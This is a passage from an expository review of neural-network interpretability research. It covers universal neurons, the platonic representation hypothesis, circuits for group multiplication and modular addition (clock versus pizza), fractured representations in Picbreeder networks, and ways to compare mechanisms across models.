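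Separately trained language models share few neurons. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared neuron activations over 100 million tokens in five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. Only 1% to 5% of neurons were universal, meaning that they consistently activated on the same inputs as a neuron in another model. These neurons usually had clear interpretations, and some had recognisable functions, such as switching off an attention head. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that universal neurons appear early in training, that over 80% of them remain universal at later stages, and that removing them makes predictions significantly worse.

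Directions in activation space might recur more often than neurons do. Bricken and colleagues, for example, found similar SAE features in two separately trained models. A more direct test is to train one dictionary on two networks together. Each latent $i$ then has one strength $f_i$ for a given token but a separate direction in each network:

$$
x_A\approx\sum_i f_i\,d_i^{A},\qquad x_B\approx\sum_i f_i\,d_i^{B}
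$$

A latent counts as shared if it helps reconstruct the activations of both networks. But a shared dictionary can also fit two untrained networks, because random weights can preserve sparse patterns in the input. To rule this out, researchers would need to show that the dictionary fits trained networks better than untrained ones, or that removing a shared latent has the same effect on both networks.

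### What the platonic representation hypothesis compares

The best-known claim about convergence is the platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it as the idea that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they differ in architecture or training data, or if one handles text and another images.

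The evidence concerns whether models represent the same inputs as similar, not whether they have the same units. Rotating all of a model's activations, like rotating queries and keys together, leaves every inner product unchanged. Even if two models had exactly the same similarities between inputs, we couldn't infer from this how to divide either model's activations into directions. If the geometry of the activations did determine a set of units, those units would recur in both models, but the matching similarities don't show that it determines any.

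The agreement may also be weaker than it first appeared. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) identifies two reasons larger models get higher similarity scores without being more alike. Chance similarity depends on a model's width, and deeper models offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. When the paper corrected for both by comparing each score with those expected by chance, the evidence that larger models converge in their overall geometry largely disappeared. Larger models still agreed more about which inputs are nearest neighbours, so the paper proposes a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis about local neighbourhoods.

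*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* objects that these measures differ in what they compare as well as in whether they are local or global. Its alternative, as described in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), joins all the inputs into a minimum spanning tree (the shortest set of links that connects every point) and counts the links two models share. This overlap also grows with model size, but the trend is weaker when the links must have similar lengths. So larger models may share an overall arrangement of inputs but not the exact distances between them.

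*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) questions whether convergence shows that all models represent a single underlying reality. Convergence also does not by itself show that models share the same units. Barez and colleagues consider the evidence for strong universality fragile, partly because it usually relies on similarity measures like these. They find better support for weak universality, in which networks share algorithms but may encode them differently.

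### One family of circuits, different members

On small mathematical tasks, researchers can sometimes work out a network's whole algorithm. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to combine the elements of a group, such as the 120 ways to reorder five objects. The network receives two reorderings, $a$ and $b$, and has to predict $ab$, the single reordering with the same effect as applying both.

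In mathematics, a representation of a group assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each element so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the networks turn $a$ and $b$ into such matrices, multiply them in the ReLU layer, and score each possible answer $c$ by

$$
\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1})\big)=\mathrm{tr}\,\rho(abc^{-1})
$$

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The score is highest when $c=ab$, because the matrix is then the identity.

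A group has several basic representations, and each gives a separate circuit. For reorderings, the simplest is the sign, which is 1 for an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. Multiplying the signs of $a$ and $b$ gives the sign of the answer, which rules out half the candidates. The standard representation uses 4×4 matrices and can identify the answer by itself.

The network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely used these two. Its embedding matrices, which turn each reordering into a vector, had a rank of 17 out of a possible 120, with one dimension for the sign and 16 for the standard representation. Of the network's 128 neurons, 7 handled the sign, 119 handled the standard representation, and 2 were never active. Removing the standard representation of $ab$ from the neurons' activations raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55.

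Fifty networks trained on this group from different seeds varied in which representations they used and how many. The sign and standard representations were the most common, three others appeared less often, and a sixth never appeared. But Chughtai and colleagues found the same general algorithm in all their tests, which covered seven groups and two architectures. They conclude that this supports weak but not strong universality, and suggest there may be a "periodic table" of features, of which each network learns some.

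Other papers dispute the proposed algorithm. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) uses cosets, which are equal-sized subsets of a group, to explain networks trained on reorderings of five and six objects. For example, we can divide the 120 reorderings of five objects into five cosets of 24 according to where the first object ends up. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) concludes that both accounts correctly describe the weights of individual neurons but don't explain precisely how the neurons combine to produce the answer. Its own explanation failed for some of the 100 networks it examined. Finding the same pattern in every network therefore doesn't establish that they all run the proposed algorithm.

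### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition is a simpler task, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock, so that 10 + 6 = 4 on a 12-hour clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add numbers modulo 59 and described two ways of doing it. Both start by placing each number on a circle:

$$
E_a=(\cos wa,\ \sin wa),\qquad w=\frac{2\pi k}{59}
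$$

The whole number $k$ sets the order of the numbers round the circle.

The clock method adds the two angles, using identities such as

$$
\cos(wa+wb)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb
$$

This requires multiplying values from the two inputs, which attention can do. The score for a possible answer $c$ is $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest for the right answer.

The pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers instead. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre of the circle, and all pairs with the same sum share that line. The network has to find the line's direction and double its angle, for which it can use the approximation

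$$
|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos 2t
$$

This method needs no multiplication of the inputs, but it does need absolute values, which a ReLU layer can compute because $|z|=\mathrm{ReLU}(z)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$. The score for $c$ is $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\cos(w(a+b-c))$. The extra factor $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$ is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, so the method is less reliable when the two numbers are far apart on the circle.

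On a 12-hour clock with $k=1$, all the pairs below add up to 4:

| Pair | Midpoint | Clock score for 4 | Pizza score for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | At hour 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | Towards hour 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 12 and 4 | Towards hour 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 6 and 10 | Towards hour 8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 and 11 | At the centre | 1 | 0 |

The pizza method fails on the last pair because every pair of opposite numbers has the same midpoint. A network can avoid this problem by using several circles with different values of $k$, since numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. One of Zhong and colleagues' networks got 32.8% of answers right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

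That network had constant attention, which can't multiply the inputs. When the researchers isolated one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's outputs, compared with 75% for the clock formula. A similar network with ordinary attention behaved more like a clock. As the researchers varied the strength of attention between these extremes, networks switched from one method to the other. Many networks used neither method, and only about a third of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circular embeddings by the researchers' strict criterion.

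*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clocks and pizzas both follow one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By the exact theorem, for example, a whole number from 0 to 90 is fixed by its remainders on division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. In the approximate version, each circle narrows the answer to a set of likely candidates, and combining several circles singles out one. The paper compares clocks and pizzas to two programs that implement the same search algorithm with different data structures.

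Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that trained networks don't use the clock method at all. They model the input to each first-layer neuron, before its ReLU, as a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$. If both waves have the same phase $\phi$, then

$$
\cos(wa+\phi)+\cos(wb+\phi)=(\cos wa+\cos wb)\cos\phi-(\sin wa+\sin wb)\sin\phi
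$$

All the neurons that share a value of $w$ then depend on two numbers, which are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint. The researchers found this pattern in hundreds of networks, with and without ordinary attention. It also appeared in one of the clock networks published by Zhong and colleagues, where two dimensions explained over 99% of the variance in the inputs to such a group of neurons. A network that received the two embeddings side by side, without adding them, used four dimensions, and the two-dimensional version is a projection of the four-dimensional one.

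If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, modular addition is no longer a good example of trained networks using two unrelated mechanisms, though it still shows that two such mechanisms are possible. But Zhong and colleagues measured differences between the networks' outputs, so whether the networks' mechanisms count as the same depends on how much detail an account must include. Networks also use circles with different values of $k$. Relabelling the numbers can make any of these circles look like any other, so an analyst could describe them as the same kind of unit or as different units.

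### The same output from different parts

A more serious possibility is that ordinary training doesn't produce clean parts. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies networks from Picbreeder, a project in which people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so one image shows the network's output for every possible input. Researchers can also draw each neuron's activations as an image.

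Kumar and colleagues compared a network that had evolved to draw a skull with one they trained by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The outputs matched, but the neurons looked very different. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes a similar comparison for a butterfly, in which the trained network's neurons had irregular, asymmetric patterns that did not match the butterfly's structure.

Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one concept with several disconnected pieces, and entangled because pieces that should be independent affect each other. They hypothesise that conventional training tends to produce such representations, possibly in large models too. Their evidence comes from small networks that each draw one image, and they don't claim that every use of gradient descent produces them.

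Picbreeder also differs from conventional training in more than how it adjusts weights. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) explains that Picbreeder favours networks in which small changes produce varied images that people find interesting, while conventional training only pushes a network towards its target. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with AI models choosing the images. One resulting network drew a skull. Changing its weights mostly still produced skulls, but no part of the network corresponded neatly to a mouth or an eye.

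Architecture also matters. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the wiring of an evolved network, randomised its other weights and retrained it. Gradient descent found some clean, symmetric features but never recovered the original solution. Repeatedly removing neurons that duplicated others also helped, and reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343. To measure the effect, the researchers changed one weight at a time and used a vision-language model to check whether the image was still recognisable. Networks cut to the same size by other methods failed this test for every weight. The scores peaked at a particular depth for each image.

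Even a fractured network may have natural units. This simple function, which is symmetric about zero, shows why:

$$
\mathrm{ReLU}(|x|-1)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1)
$$

A network that follows the left side computes the distance from zero and applies one threshold to it. A network that follows the right side has separate thresholds for positive and negative inputs. Changing a threshold affects both halves of the graph in the first network but only one half in the second. The second network is fractured because nothing in it represents the symmetry, but it still has two definite parts with separate functions.

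So differences between networks' units, such as the varying representations in the group networks, don't show that each network lacks natural units of its own. Natural units don't have to match human concepts, so a network with fractured representations could still have them. A severely entangled network might not, because an analyst couldn't remove one part without disturbing the rest. VPD's finding that a typical token needs only about 2% of subcomponents is some evidence against severe entanglement in the four-layer language model.

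### Comparing mechanisms in the weights

The group networks provide the closest thing to a comparison of weight-level mechanisms, because Chughtai and colleagues could identify the representations in the embedding matrices. But they already knew from mathematics which representations were possible, and nobody has such a list for language. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares four small language models trained from different seeds, using a measure of how their attention heads respond to different tokens. The models had very similar large-scale structure, but also some differences that the paper doesn't explain. This comparison is much coarser than one between individual mechanisms. The VPD comparisons discussed earlier were between decompositions of a single trained model, so they don't show whether a second model would have the same mechanisms.

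Researchers could compare VPD's results for two language models by running both models on the same text and correlating the causal importance of each subcomponent in one with that of each subcomponent in the other. They would also need to check that removing correlated subcomponents changed the models' predictions in similar ways, because two subcomponents can matter on the same tokens for different reasons. Cosine similarity between subcomponents wouldn't work, because the residual stream has no fixed axes and so a direction in one model has no automatic counterpart in another.

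They would then have to compare the disagreement between models with the disagreement between repeated runs on one model, because VPD runs with different seeds already disagree a good deal. The disagreement between models would be evidence that they have different mechanisms only if it were larger than the disagreement between runs.
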